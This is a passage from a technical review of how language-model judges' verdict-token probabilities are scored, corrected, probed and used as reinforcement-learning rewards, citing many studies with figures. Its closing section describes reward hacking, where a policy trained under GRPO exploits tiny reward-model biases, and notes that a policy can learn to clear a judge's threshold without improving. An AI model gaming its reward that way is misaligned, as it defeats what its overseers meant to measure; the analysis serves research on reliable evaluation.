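A constant shift cannot change a rank correlation, so the template must have reordered the frames. This is probably because it ends the user's turn after "The answer is:", so the model starts a new reply instead of completing the sentence. Other openings then take probability from "True", and the amount can vary from frame to frame. Because the score here is log P(True) alone, that variation changes the reward. The ratio of "True" to "False" might have been less affected, but the experiment did not test it.

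The effect may differ for judges trained to reply in chat format. Some commercial interfaces always apply a template, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why their method did worse with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with Qwen3-VL 8B.

A label's leading space can also change scores. *Mind the Gap* compared letter tokens with and without the space on MMLU across 15 models. For the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, reading the letter together with its space raised accuracy from 61.5% to 63.9% and lowered ECE from 0.026 to 0.005. For the pretrained Gemma 3 4B, ECE fell from 0.074 to 0.017, but it stayed at 0.20 for the instruction-tuned version, so reading the right token evidently does not correct the overconfidence that comes with tuning.

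On the HellaSwag test, the choice of token changed the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B by more than 11 percentage points. The choice mattered less once a model had written out its reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracy gap fell from 2.5 points to a statistically insignificant 0.5, although ECE still improved from 0.064 to 0.038. Prompt order mattered far more for the same model, since putting the answer choices before the question cut its accuracy from 63.9% to 48.0%.

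### When the first token is not the verdict

*My Answer is C* found that the letter with the highest first-token probability is often not the answer the model goes on to write. On MMLU, the two disagreed on 51.4% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version, even though the models were instructed to give only a single letter. The lowest rate among the six models was 9.0%, for Mixtral 8x7B.

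Accuracy fell less than one might expect from these rates. The smallest Llama 2 model was 34.9% accurate when scored by its first token and 41.0% when scored by its written answer, and the largest was 53.9% and 55.6% accurate. In five of the six models, written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the researchers shuffled the options.

Later models still have the problem. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) measured how often the most probable first token was a valid answer letter, with and without the fixed prefix "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" at the start of the model's reply. The table gives results on MMLU. Accuracy is calculated by comparing only the letters' probabilities, just as a verdict score uses only the probabilities of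 the verdict tokens.

| Model | Valid first token, no prefix | With prefix | Accuracy, no prefix | With prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Llama 3.1 would rarely have started its reply with an answer letter, but the letter with the highest probability was correct on 63.1% of questions. So comparing only the labels' probabilities can give a usable ranking even when nearly all the probability is on other tokens. This doesn't always work, though. Gemma 2 9B scored 33.9% without the prefix and 72.1% with it.

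The prefix also improved calibration. On MMLU, it reduced a variant of ECE from 0.206 to 0.129 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.187 to 0.167 for Phi-4. Instructing the model to answer only with one of the options was less reliable and lowered Mistral Nemo's accuracy from 65.1% to 58.1%.

The first token of a reply can match a label without being the verdict. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is only an article. Similarly, a Yes/No judge might begin a favourable reply with "No errors found", which would count towards the unfavourable label. Such replies are most likely for good answers, so the resulting shift in score depends on the answer and can change the ranking.

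Newer models may concentrate even more of their probability on a habitual opening. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, a Gemma 4 model put 0.995 of its probability on one first token, but it solved the mathematics problems about equally often when forced to start with any of the other top 20 tokens, so its preference was mostly about phrasing. The model was writing solutions instead of verdicts, but the result shows why a very high first-token probability need not mean confidence in a decision.

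Reading the wrong token cannot be the only cause of prompt sensitivity, because prompt wording has also changed verdicts decided by majority over repeated runs, which do not depend on first-token probabilities. *JudgeSense* (2026) cites an earlier study of two judges from one provider that repeated each evaluation 50 times. Prompts with the same meaning changed the majority outcome in a quarter of cases. *JudgeSense* also describes the opposing argument, made by some researchers, that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of log-probability scoring and rigid answer matching.

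### Paraphrases, rubrics and irrelevant changes

The answer and the user's question can also change in ways that should not matter. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied ten such changes to pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Three of the 26 reward models they tested were general language models used as pairwise judges. Each judge wrote a short explanation, and the log-probabilities it then gave to "A" and "B" served as the two answers' rewards. The paper measures confidence in the better answer as the sigmoid of its reward minus the other answer's reward, which equals the probability of the better answer's letter, normalised over "A" and "B".

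The table shows the results for chat replies. Each figure is the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so a negative figure means confidence rose. An asterisk marks a statistically significant fall.

| Change | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In the user's question* | | | |
| Emphasis, such as quotation marks | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
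| Extra spaces around punctuation | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Random username | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.15* |
| Random web link | −0.01 | 0.24* | 0.02 |
| Typing errors | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.30 |
| *In the answers* | | | |
| Longer text | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.21* |
| Markdown formatting | 0.31* | 0.08 | 0.17* |
| Synonyms | −0.22 | 0.26* | 0.11* |
| Translation | 0.23* | 0.24* | 0.14* |
| Translation, longer text and Markdown | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.21 |

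Changing the answers had more effect than changing the question. A ratio of 0.24 would mean that confidence fell in about 59% of pairs if the changes in confidence were normally distributed, but Zang and colleagues show that they often are not. The ratio also doesn't measure how far confidence fell, because a consistent drop of 0.01 can produce the same ratio as a drop of 0.20 that varies widely between pairs.

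The average changes also give little information about reordering. If a change in wording raises confidence in half the pairs and lowers it equally in the rest, the average change is zero even though some verdicts may have flipped. The significance test detects only falls, so it does not flag the effect of typing errors on Qwen3 8B, which is larger than any of that judge's significant effects. Because the judges wrote an explanation before giving a verdict, some of the movement may come from differences between explanations.

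Judges seemed steadier than discriminative reward models. Translation had an effect of 0.14 to 0.24 on the three judges, compared with a median of 0.47 for the 21 discriminative models. Three judges are too few for a firm conclusion, and their prompt included an instruction to ignore style, formatting, length and language, which discriminative models do not normally receive. Across all types of reward model, the effects were much smaller for mathematics and code than for chat and safety.

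Zang and colleagues also used each of ten reward models to train two policies, one on clean data and one on perturbed data. The policy trained on perturbed data beat the other less often when the reward model's measured weakness was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.88. They used five models with low weakness and five with high weakness, and leaving out the middle makes a strong correlation easier to obtain.

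Studies of rubrics mostly record agreement or grades, so they show only indirectly how probabilities move. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) replaced a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction. When Qwen3 32B judged tool use by Llama 3.3 70B, this change lowered agreement with the reference labels by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. With another judge and another model under test, the effect differed in size and, on hard queries, sometimes in direction. Small edits, such as deleting an instruction to give full marks by default, could also shift agreement by 1 to 5 points. That edit changes the default grade and might act mainly as a constant shift.

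*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that grades changed with the reference answer in the prompt, the symbols used for the grades, and the order of the score descriptions. It recommends listing scores from highest to lowest, labelling them with letters or Roman numerals, and supplying a reference answer that deserves full marks. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compared an original rubric with reversed and paraphrased versions, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Scores tended to shift more under methods that fed the rubric directly to the judge than under methods that adjusted the scores afterwards.

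A score that never moves isn't necessarily good either, since a judge whose verdicts depend little on the criterion would also look very robust in a paraphrase test. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations and kept the replies the same, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% of the verdicts on Gemma's replies and 32.2% of those on LLaMA's did. Mistral 7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand, but some faulty reversals may remain. Even so, the low rates suggest that the verdicts depended heavily on something other than the stated criterion.

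### Which decoding settings matter

Decoding settings control how a program picks tokens from the model's distribution. They cannot affect the score if the program reads a direct judge's raw distribution right after the prompt, because they take effect later. They matter when the software applies them before returning the probabilities, or when the judge writes a rationale before its verdict.

| Setting | Raw probability, no rationale | Raw probability after a rationale |
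|---|---|---|
| Random seed | No effect | Can change the rationale |
| Temperature or top-p used only for sampling | No effect | Can change the rationale |
| Temperature or top-p applied before the probabilities are returned | Distorts the score | Distorts the score and can change the rationale |
| Repetition penalty applied before the probabilities are returned | Distorts the score | Distorts the score and can change the rationale |

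With two single-token labels, temperature changes the level of the scores but not their order. A change in the rationale is more serious because it can move one answer's score from nearly 1 to nearly 0 without changing the others. Greedy decoding removes the random variation, but the score still depends on a single rationale, which may be wrong.

A repetition penalty, which is easy to overlook, can also change the score. In its common form, it divides the positive logits of tokens that have already appeared in the text by a fixed factor. Suppose "Yes" and "No" have logits of 20.00 and 19.06, for a score of 0.72. If both words have appeared, a factor of 1.1 lowers the score only to 0.70. If only "Yes" has appeared, its logit falls to 18.18 and the score drops to 0.29. Which words have appeared can depend on the answer or the rationale, so the penalty can change how answers rank. Developers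 should switch the penalty off when they read verdict probabilities.

### Numerical precision and batches

Even with identical text and settings, a model can return slightly different logits from one run to the next. Computers round after arithmetic operations, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has eight significant binary digits. It rounds 256 + 1 back to 256, so adding 1 twice leaves 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the hardware splits up the sums. Most hardware adds at a higher precision than bfloat16, but small differences still remain after results are rounded between the network's layers.

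The number format of the logits limits how finely a score can vary. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.125. If both label logits fall in that range and the software stores them in bfloat16, the smallest positive margin between them is 0.125, which gives a score of 0.53. Only 73 different scores are then possible between 0.01 and 0.99, so different answers can tie. Converting the stored logits to 32 bits before the softmax does not recover the lost digits. Computing them in 32 bits from the start reduces the step to about 0.000002.

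For a direct judge, moving one label's logit by one step of 0.125 changes a score from 0.50 to 0.53, or from 0.95 to 0.956. Rounding errors differ between answers, so they can change how the answers rank, but only when the margins are already very close.

A written rationale can magnify the same small errors. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in their logits can switch which one greedy decoding picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. If each token in a 500-token rationale had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching, 39% of repeated runs would diverge somewhere. Most of these switches would probably change only the wording, but some would change the verdict.

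As a rough guide, rerunning the same prompt in *AgentJudgeBench* changed the results far less than changing the prompt's format, which moved them by 5 to 6 points. The variation between runs depends on the model, hardware and software. A developer can measure it by scoring a few hundred answers twice, once one at a time and once in large batches, and comparing the margins. If the typical difference is 0.1, the program should treat two answers whose margins differ by 0.05 as tied.

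## Correcting the score or reading the judge another way

A developer with some labelled answers can correct a judge's scores without retraining the judge. The simplest methods apply the same function to every score. Some also use information about the answer. Others replace the verdict score with one computed from the judge's internal activations, the numbers its network calculates while producing a verdict.

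### Fitting a curve to labelled answers

The standard procedure is to score a set of labelled answers, fit a curve that maps those scores to the observed success rates, and then apply the same curve to every new score. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds margin $m$ by a number $T$, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on the labelled answers. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope $a$ and a shift $b$:

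$$s' = \sigma(a\,m + b)$$

A slope $a$ below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and the shift $b$ raises or lowers all the margins by the same amount. Temperature scaling is the case in which $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. The base-rate correction described earlier is the case in which $a = 1$ and $b$ comes from the two base rates.

Suppose a developer has 200 labelled answers. The judge gave 100 of them a margin of 0, and 20 of these are right. It gave the other 100 a margin of 4, and 70 of these are right. With only two different margins, Platt scaling can match both success rates exactly. At a margin of 0 the corrected log-odds must be ln(0.2/0.8), so $b$ is −1.39. At a margin of 4 they must be ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so $a$ is (0.85 + 1.39)/4, or 0.56. With real data, the margins take many values, and software finds the best $a$ and $b$ numerically.

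| Margin | Raw score | After temperature scaling (T = 4.72) | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Temperature scaling corrects the scores of 0.98 but cannot change the scores of 0.50, even though only 20% of the answers with that score are right. Under Platt scaling, a raw score of about 0.92 corresponds to an even chance of being right. The last row is a guess based on the shape of the curve, because no labelled answer had a margin near 6.

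Isotonic regression assumes only that the success rate never falls as the score rises. It starts with the observed success rate at each score and merges neighbouring scores whose rates are out of order. For example, if equal numbers of answers scored 0.80 and 0.90, with success rates of 50% and 40%, both scores become 0.45. This flexibility helps when the true curve isn't S-shaped, but the method needs more labelled answers to fit reliably and creates ties between answers whose raw scores differed.

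### What one curve cannot repair

Applying an increasing curve to the judge's scores can correct their values but not their order, so best-of-N will still choose a polished wrong answer over a correct one if the wrong answer scored higher.

A single curve also averages over differences between topics. Suppose half the answers that score 0.90 are about algebra, where 95% of them are right, and half are about geometry, where 55% are. The fitted curve maps 0.90 to 0.75, which is correct on average but 0.20 too low for algebra and 0.20 too high for geometry. Fitting a separate curve for each topic would fix this, if each topic had enough labels. It wouldn't change which answer best-of-N selects, because all the candidates answer the same question and therefore use the same curve.

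Correction can change how answers rank when a program adds up scores on several criteria. Suppose answer X scores 0.9 and 0.6 on two criteria and answer Y scores 0.6 and 0.8, so X wins by 1.5 to 1.4. If labelled data show that the judge is too generous on the first criterion, and the correction curve for that criterion lowers 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5, Y wins by 1.3 to 1.2.

### Corrections without labels

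Some methods estimate the judge's preference for a label word without labelled answers. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) give the model a content-free input such as "N/A" and rescale the label probabilities so that they are equal for this input. With two labels, this subtracts the content-free input's log-odds from every margin, as Holtzman and colleagues' correction does with a neutral text.

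The method suits classification better than judging, because "N/A" is a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, not a neutral one, and a good judge might score it 0.02. Subtracting its log-odds margin of −3.89 from every other answer's margin would raise a wrong answer's score from 0.10 to 0.84. A neutral input is easier to construct in pairwise judging. If the judge sees the same text as both answers, any preference for "A" comes from the letter or the position.

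*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses real inputs instead, dividing each label's probability by its average over a batch of unlabelled examples. This works if favourable and unfavourable cases are about equally common. But suppose a perfectly calibrated judge scores a batch in which 75% of the answers are right. Its average score is 0.75, so the correction subtracts ln 3, or 1.10, from every margin. An answer with a 75% chance of being right then scores 0.50. A developer who knows the true share of right answers can shift the average to that share instead of to one half.

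### Matching the distribution of human ratings

For judges that give grades, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, adapt a method from educational testing. Their streaming quantile matching replaces each judge grade with the human grade at the same percentile:

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

Here $F_J(j)$ is the share of the judge's grades at or below $j$, and $F_H^{-1}$ gives the human grade at that percentile. "Streaming" means the method updates both distributions after each new labelled example.

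Suppose a judge gives 10% of answers a 3, 30% a 4 and 60% a 5, while people give 5% a 1, 15% a 2, 30% a 3, 30% a 4 and 20% a 5. The judge's 4 reaches the 40th percentile, where the human grade is 3, so it becomes a 3. Its 3 reaches the 10th percentile and becomes a 2. Its 5 reaches the 100th percentile and stays a 5, so 60% of answers keep the top grade, although people give it to only 20%.

Subasic and colleagues tested this on five datasets of human ratings from 1 to 5, with four judges that included GPT-5 and Qwen3 30B. The median error on new examples was 0.53 points, 31% lower than for the raw grades, and the share of exact matches rose by 31% to 0.55. Correction left the median rank correlation with human ratings at 0.494. Using 200 labelled examples gave errors about as low as using all of them. On BiGGen Bench, where every question has its own rubric, no method's error came within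 5% of the cross-dataset average for methods fitted on all the data.

The method matches the distribution of the judge's scores to the distribution of human grades, without using which human grade belongs to which answer. A judge that graded at random would also get a realistic distribution of grades, so the match is little evidence of accuracy. The method also converts yes/no odds into grades of 0 or 1, not probabilities. If people accept 30% of answers, it maps the top 30% of verdict scores to 1 and the rest to 0.

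A variant keeps the judge's probabilities for all the grades but replaces the value of each grade, which can change how answers rank by expected grade. For example, one answer might get a 3 or a 5 with equal probability, while another gets a 4 with probability 0.95 and a 5 with probability 0.05. Their expected grades are 4.00 and 4.05 before the correction. With the mapping above, they become 3.50 and 3.10, so the first answer now ranks higher. This variant matched the human distribution more closely than the basic method did, but its median error was the same.

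### Corrections that depend on the answer

To correct errors that affect only some answers, a method needs to know more than the score. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses multicalibration, which requires the scores to be right on average within many overlapping groups as well as overall. For a group $g$ and a band of scores $I$, the aim is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y - s \mid g,\; s \in I\,] \approx 0$$

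One such group might contain the pairs in which the first answer is much longer. If the judge is 80% confident in those longer answers but people prefer them only 60% of the time, the method lowers the scores in that group without changing similar scores outside it.

The developer doesn't have to name the groups. A language model turns both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content, and the program compresses the difference between the two lists. An algorithm called MCGrad then searches these features, together with the judge's score, for groups with systematic errors and corrects those errors. The experiments used confidences stated by the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, not verdict-token probabilities, but the procedure accepts any score between 0 and 1.

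The table compares it with temperature scaling on five sets of paired answers. Log loss is the average cross-entropy, so lower is better. Platt scaling gave the same rounded figures as temperature scaling.

| Test set | Pairs | Accuracy, raw | Temperature | Multicalibration | Log loss, raw | Temperature | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
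| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

A single fitted temperature accounts for more than half of the improvement in log loss on every set except RewardBench. Gains in accuracy are harder to get because they require changing some verdicts. Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5, so it should not change accuracy, and its gains of one or two points probably come from how the software treats ties or rounding. Multicalibration adds one to five points over temperature scaling.

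It also reduced the largest calibration errors by a median of 64% in groups defined by answer position, 60% in those defined by answer length and 46% in those defined by model family. Giving the algorithm information about which pairs belonged to these groups reduced the length errors by about another third on average. The improvements were less consistent on the two smallest sets.

Multicalibration needs many more labels than Platt scaling. Each PKU test fitted the correction on about 59,000 labelled pairs, and with that much data the correction is partly a new reward model that learns human preferences from the embeddings. The main experiments took the embeddings from the judge's last hidden state and reached an accuracy of 0.93 on RewardBench. With embeddings from a separate model of 0.6 billion parameters, accuracy was 0.91, compared with 0.88 for temperature scaling.

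### Reading the judge's activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts the right verdict from a language model's activations, while the model itself stays unchanged. It is closely related to the verdict score. Since each logit is the inner product of a token's weights and the hidden representation $h$ at the verdict position, the log-odds margin is

$$z_Y - z_N = (u_Y - u_N)\cdot h$$

where $u_Y$ and $u_N$ are the weights for "Yes" and "No". A linear probe replaces this fixed combination with weights $w$ and a shift $b$ learned from labelled examples:

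$$s_{\text{probe}} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

A simplified example shows why this can change the order of answers. Suppose $h$ holds only two numbers, one for polish and one for soundness. A polished wrong answer has (3, −1) and a clumsy correct one has (0, 2). If the verdict weights are 1 for polish and 0.2 for soundness, the margins are 2.8 and 0.4, so the wrong answer scores higher. A probe that learned weights of 0 and 1 would score them −1 and 2, which puts the correct answer first. Platt scaling could not make this correction, because it uses only the margins.

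A real hidden representation has thousands of numbers, so a probe can also pick up accidental features of its training data. Developers can use probes only if they can read the model's activations, which commercial interfaces normally do not return.

### Finding errors with a small review budget

Gulati and Wunder compared a probe with the yes/no score for three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model solved problems from GSM8K and MATH and then judged its own solutions. The probe read the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions in the text. Using the training data, they picked the 32 heads that best separated right solutions from wrong ones. They then trained five small neural networks on those heads and averaged the networks' scores, so their main probe was not linear.

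The test simulates a company that can check only 5% of its model's answers. Each score flags the 5% of answers it rates lowest, and the better score is the one that flags more of the errors. The last two columns, calculated from the reported figures, give the share of flagged answers that were wrong.

| Model and dataset | Wrong answers | Errors found, yes/no score | Errors found, probe | Flagged and wrong, yes/no score | Flagged and wrong, probe |
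|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.7% | 32% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 50% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 43% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 85% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 79% | 100% |

The probe found 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors. The gains on MATH were small partly because flagging 5% of the answers can catch only a limited share of the errors. When 49.4% of answers are wrong, that share is at most 10.1%, which the probe for Llama reached.

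The advantage was less consistent with larger budgets. At 20% review, the difference was no longer clear for Gemma and Qwen on GSM8K. For Qwen on GSM8K, the probe found 9.3 points more of the errors at 5% review, even though the two scores had similar AUROCs (0.858 for the probe and 0.873 for the yes/no score). This is possible because AUROC measures the whole ranking, while a small review budget covers only the lowest-ranked items.

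In another experiment, the model solved the 10% of GSM8K problems with the lowest scores five more times, and the majority answer was used. For Llama, choosing these problems with the probe gave an accuracy 1.22 points higher than choosing them with the yes/no score. For Gemma, which had a better judge and fewer errors to repair, there was no difference.

These gains disappeared when a probe trained on one dataset was tested on the other. Its AUROC was between 0.040 and 0.270 lower than that of a probe trained on the target dataset, and the raw yes/no score beat it in five of six cases. For Llama, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.595 on MATH, against 0.696 for the yes/no score. A classifier that used only seven surface features, such as the solution's length and its number of digits, did better than both, at 0.771. The MATH runs also used lower numerical precision and allowed longer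 solutions, so the change of dataset may not be the only cause.

The probe learned from thousands of labelled answers, while the yes/no score used none. Platt scaling would not make this comparison fairer, since it cannot change which answers fall in the lowest 5%. Gulati and Wunder suggest training a classifier on the yes/no score, surface features and other signals from the model's output, but they do not test one, so it is unclear how much of the probe's advantage comes from the activations rather than the labels.

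### Probes for rubric judges

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested a linear probe on Qwen3 models judging whether an answer meets a single rubric criterion. The probe reads the hidden representation at the end of the prompt. GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the results measure agreement with GPT-4o. In an audit of 600 decisions from a general-purpose rubric set, a person agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9%, weighted by importance.

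The table gives macro-F1 results on rubrics for science questions. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "Yes" and "No", where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. "Log-probability" is the verdict score with a cut-off of 0.5.

| Model | Printed verdict | Printed, fine-tuned | Log-probability | Log-probability, fine-tuned | Probe | Probe, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
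| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.607 | 0.433 | 0.605 | 0.793 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.708 | 0.449 | 0.520 | 0.835 | 0.828 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.496 | 0.673 | 0.738 | 0.794 | 0.851 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.609 | 0.642 | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.864 | 0.861 |

The probe's lead over the log-probability was 0.386 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.108 for the largest one. On the general-purpose rubrics, the lead shrank to 0.007 at 8 billion parameters, where the probe's weighted accuracy was 0.914 and the log-probability's was 0.907.

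Some of the gap for the small models may come from log-probability margins that are shifted towards "Yes", which moving the cut-off could correct. The paper tuned the probe's cut-off on labelled data but fixed the cut-off for log-probabilities. The reported errors suggest that about 60% of the science criteria were met, so a judge that always answered "Yes" would have a macro-F1 of about 0.38, not far below 0.449. Suppose the margin of "Yes" over "No" were around 5 for criteria that were met and around 2 for the others. A cut-off of 0 would accept everything, but a cut-off of 3.5 would separate the two groups perfectly. The paper does not report AUROC, which would measure how well the log-probabilities rank the answers regardless of the cut-off.

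Fine-tuning had mixed effects. It raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's printed-verdict result from 0.443 to 0.708 on science rubrics and from 0.518 to 0.902 on general rubrics, where printed verdicts then did better than the probe. But on the general rubrics it lowered the same model's log-probability result from 0.766 to 0.713 and the largest model's printed-verdict result from 0.888 to 0.846. The probes changed little or got slightly worse. A mismatch in format may be partly responsible, since fine-tuning taught the models to print verdicts for a whole rubric at once, while in the tests they judged one criterion at a time.

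The probe needed fairly few labels, and the 1.7-billion-parameter probe reached 0.805 with 100 training questions, or roughly 1,500 criterion labels. It also kept more of its accuracy on new material than Gulati and Wunder's probes did, perhaps because the prompt states each criterion and the probe has to recognise only whether an answer satisfies it. Trained on science rubrics and tested on medical ones, it scored 0.718, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine. On a larger test set in which half the answers came from two unfamiliar models, the probe scored 0.741 and the log-probability 0.424.

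### A probe as a training reward

The same study used the judges' scores as rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on science questions with GRPO. GPT-4o then graded the trained models on 100 new questions.

| Reward | Final score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| Probe, 0.6B | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| Probe, 1.7B | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| Probe, 4B | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
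| Probe, 8B | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| Printed verdict, 8B | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter probe gave the best result and needed less than a tenth of the judging time of the 8-billion-parameter judge that printed its verdicts. However, the intervals for these two results overlap, and the table compares only one training run per reward. At 8 billion parameters, the printed verdicts gave a better result than the probe (0.594 against 0.506), although the probe of that size had been the most accurate judge on fixed science answers.

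The likely reason is saturation. The paper examined eight groups of four answers from late in training for three of the judges. The 8-billion-parameter probe gave every answer a reward above 0.95. Its rewards had an average standard deviation of 0.0005 within groups, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and 0.102 for the printed verdicts. The probes also seem to have been poorly calibrated on the answers that training produced. The mean reward was 0.911 for the smaller probe and 1.000 for the larger one, far above the GPT-4o scores of 0.643 and 0.506, although those scores come from different questions.

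The study did not use the log-probability judge as a reward, so its results do not show whether a probe trains a better policy than the verdict score from the same model.

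## The score as a reward in reinforcement learning

A program can turn a verdict score of 0.7 into a training reward by using 0.7 itself, sampling a verdict that will be "Yes" 70% of the time, or taking the most probable word, "Yes", and giving the answer a reward of 1. How much this choice matters depends largely on how the training algorithm scales its rewards.

### Sampled verdicts and soft rewards

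Let $p$ be the score of answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $h$ be the hard reward from a verdict sampled at temperature 1. If the outside mass is zero, $h$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its average is $p$. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, multiplies each reward by the gradient of the answer's log-probability under the policy $\pi$. Averaged over many samples, the two rewards give the same update:

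$$\mathbb{E}\big[h\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Subtracting the group's mean reward preserves this equality, because the mean of the hard rewards equals, on average, the mean of the scores. If the judge sometimes prints other words and the program counts them as 0, the average hard reward is the raw probability of "Yes" instead of the verdict score.

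Sampling the verdict also adds noise with a variance of $p(1-p)$. Suppose a policy's answers have a mean score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Their hard rewards have a variance of 0.24, of which 0.01 comes from differences between the answers and 0.23 from sampling the verdicts. A soft reward removes the 0.23. It removes much less when most scores are already near 0 or 1, as they usually are after the judge writes a rationale.

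*Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the sampled form as existing practice for rubric judges, with a criterion earning its full weight if the judge's sampled token is "True" and nothing if it is "False". *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) samples several verdicts per criterion and combines them. Averaging $K$ independent verdicts reduces the variance from sampling to $p(1-p)/K$. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), which trains a model on another model's verdicts, calculates that the standard error can still be as high as 0.158 with ten verdicts.

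Taking the judge's most probable word as the verdict, instead of sampling one, changes what the policy learns. Suppose one style of answer always scores 0.55, while another scores 0.95 half the time and 0.45 the other half. The second style has the higher average score, at 0.70. But when the most probable word decides the reward, the first style always gets 1 and the second gets 1 only half the time, so training favours the first. The policy learns to get its answers just above 0.5 and gains nothing from improving them further.

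### Small gaps and large advantages

Sampled and soft rewards are no longer equal under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers score 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, the standard deviation is 0.0071, so a gap of 0.01 from the mean becomes an advantage of 1.41.

| Score | Advantage, soft reward | Advantage, most probable word | Average advantage, sampled verdict |
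|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | +1.41 | 0 | +0.02 |

The most probable word is "Yes" for all four answers, so hard rewards based on it give the policy no training signal. Sampled verdicts are all "Yes" in 92% of cases. In most of the rest, one answer gets a "No" and an advantage of −1.73. This happens three times as often to the answer scored 0.97 as to the one scored 0.99. On average, sampled verdicts push the policy in the same direction as the soft rewards, but only about one-sixtieth as strongly.

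A group of two answers shows the difference most simply. The soft rewards always produce advantages of +1 and −1, however close the scores are. With sampled verdicts, the average advantage of the first answer is

$$p_1(1-p_2) - (1-p_1)\,p_2 = p_1 - p_2$$

Sampled verdicts therefore preserve the size of the gap on average, whereas soft rewards keep only its sign. Whether soft rewards are better depends on whether small gaps reflect real differences in quality.

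*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as a true value plus random noise. If real quality differences in a group of high-scoring answers have a standard deviation of 0.003 and the noise has one of 0.006, the real differences account for only a fifth of the variance in the rewards, and therefore in the advantages. In the paper's experiments with a discriminative reward model, computing advantages without dividing by the group's standard deviation improved both the quality and the diversity of the trained model's replies. The paper also finds that the division has little effect when rewards are sparse and free of noise.

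*Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes reward hacking in image generation to "illusory advantage", a large advantage that comes from a tiny gap in reward. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was supposed to measure. The images in a group often look alike and get nearly the same score, so the policy learns to exploit tiny biases in the reward model.

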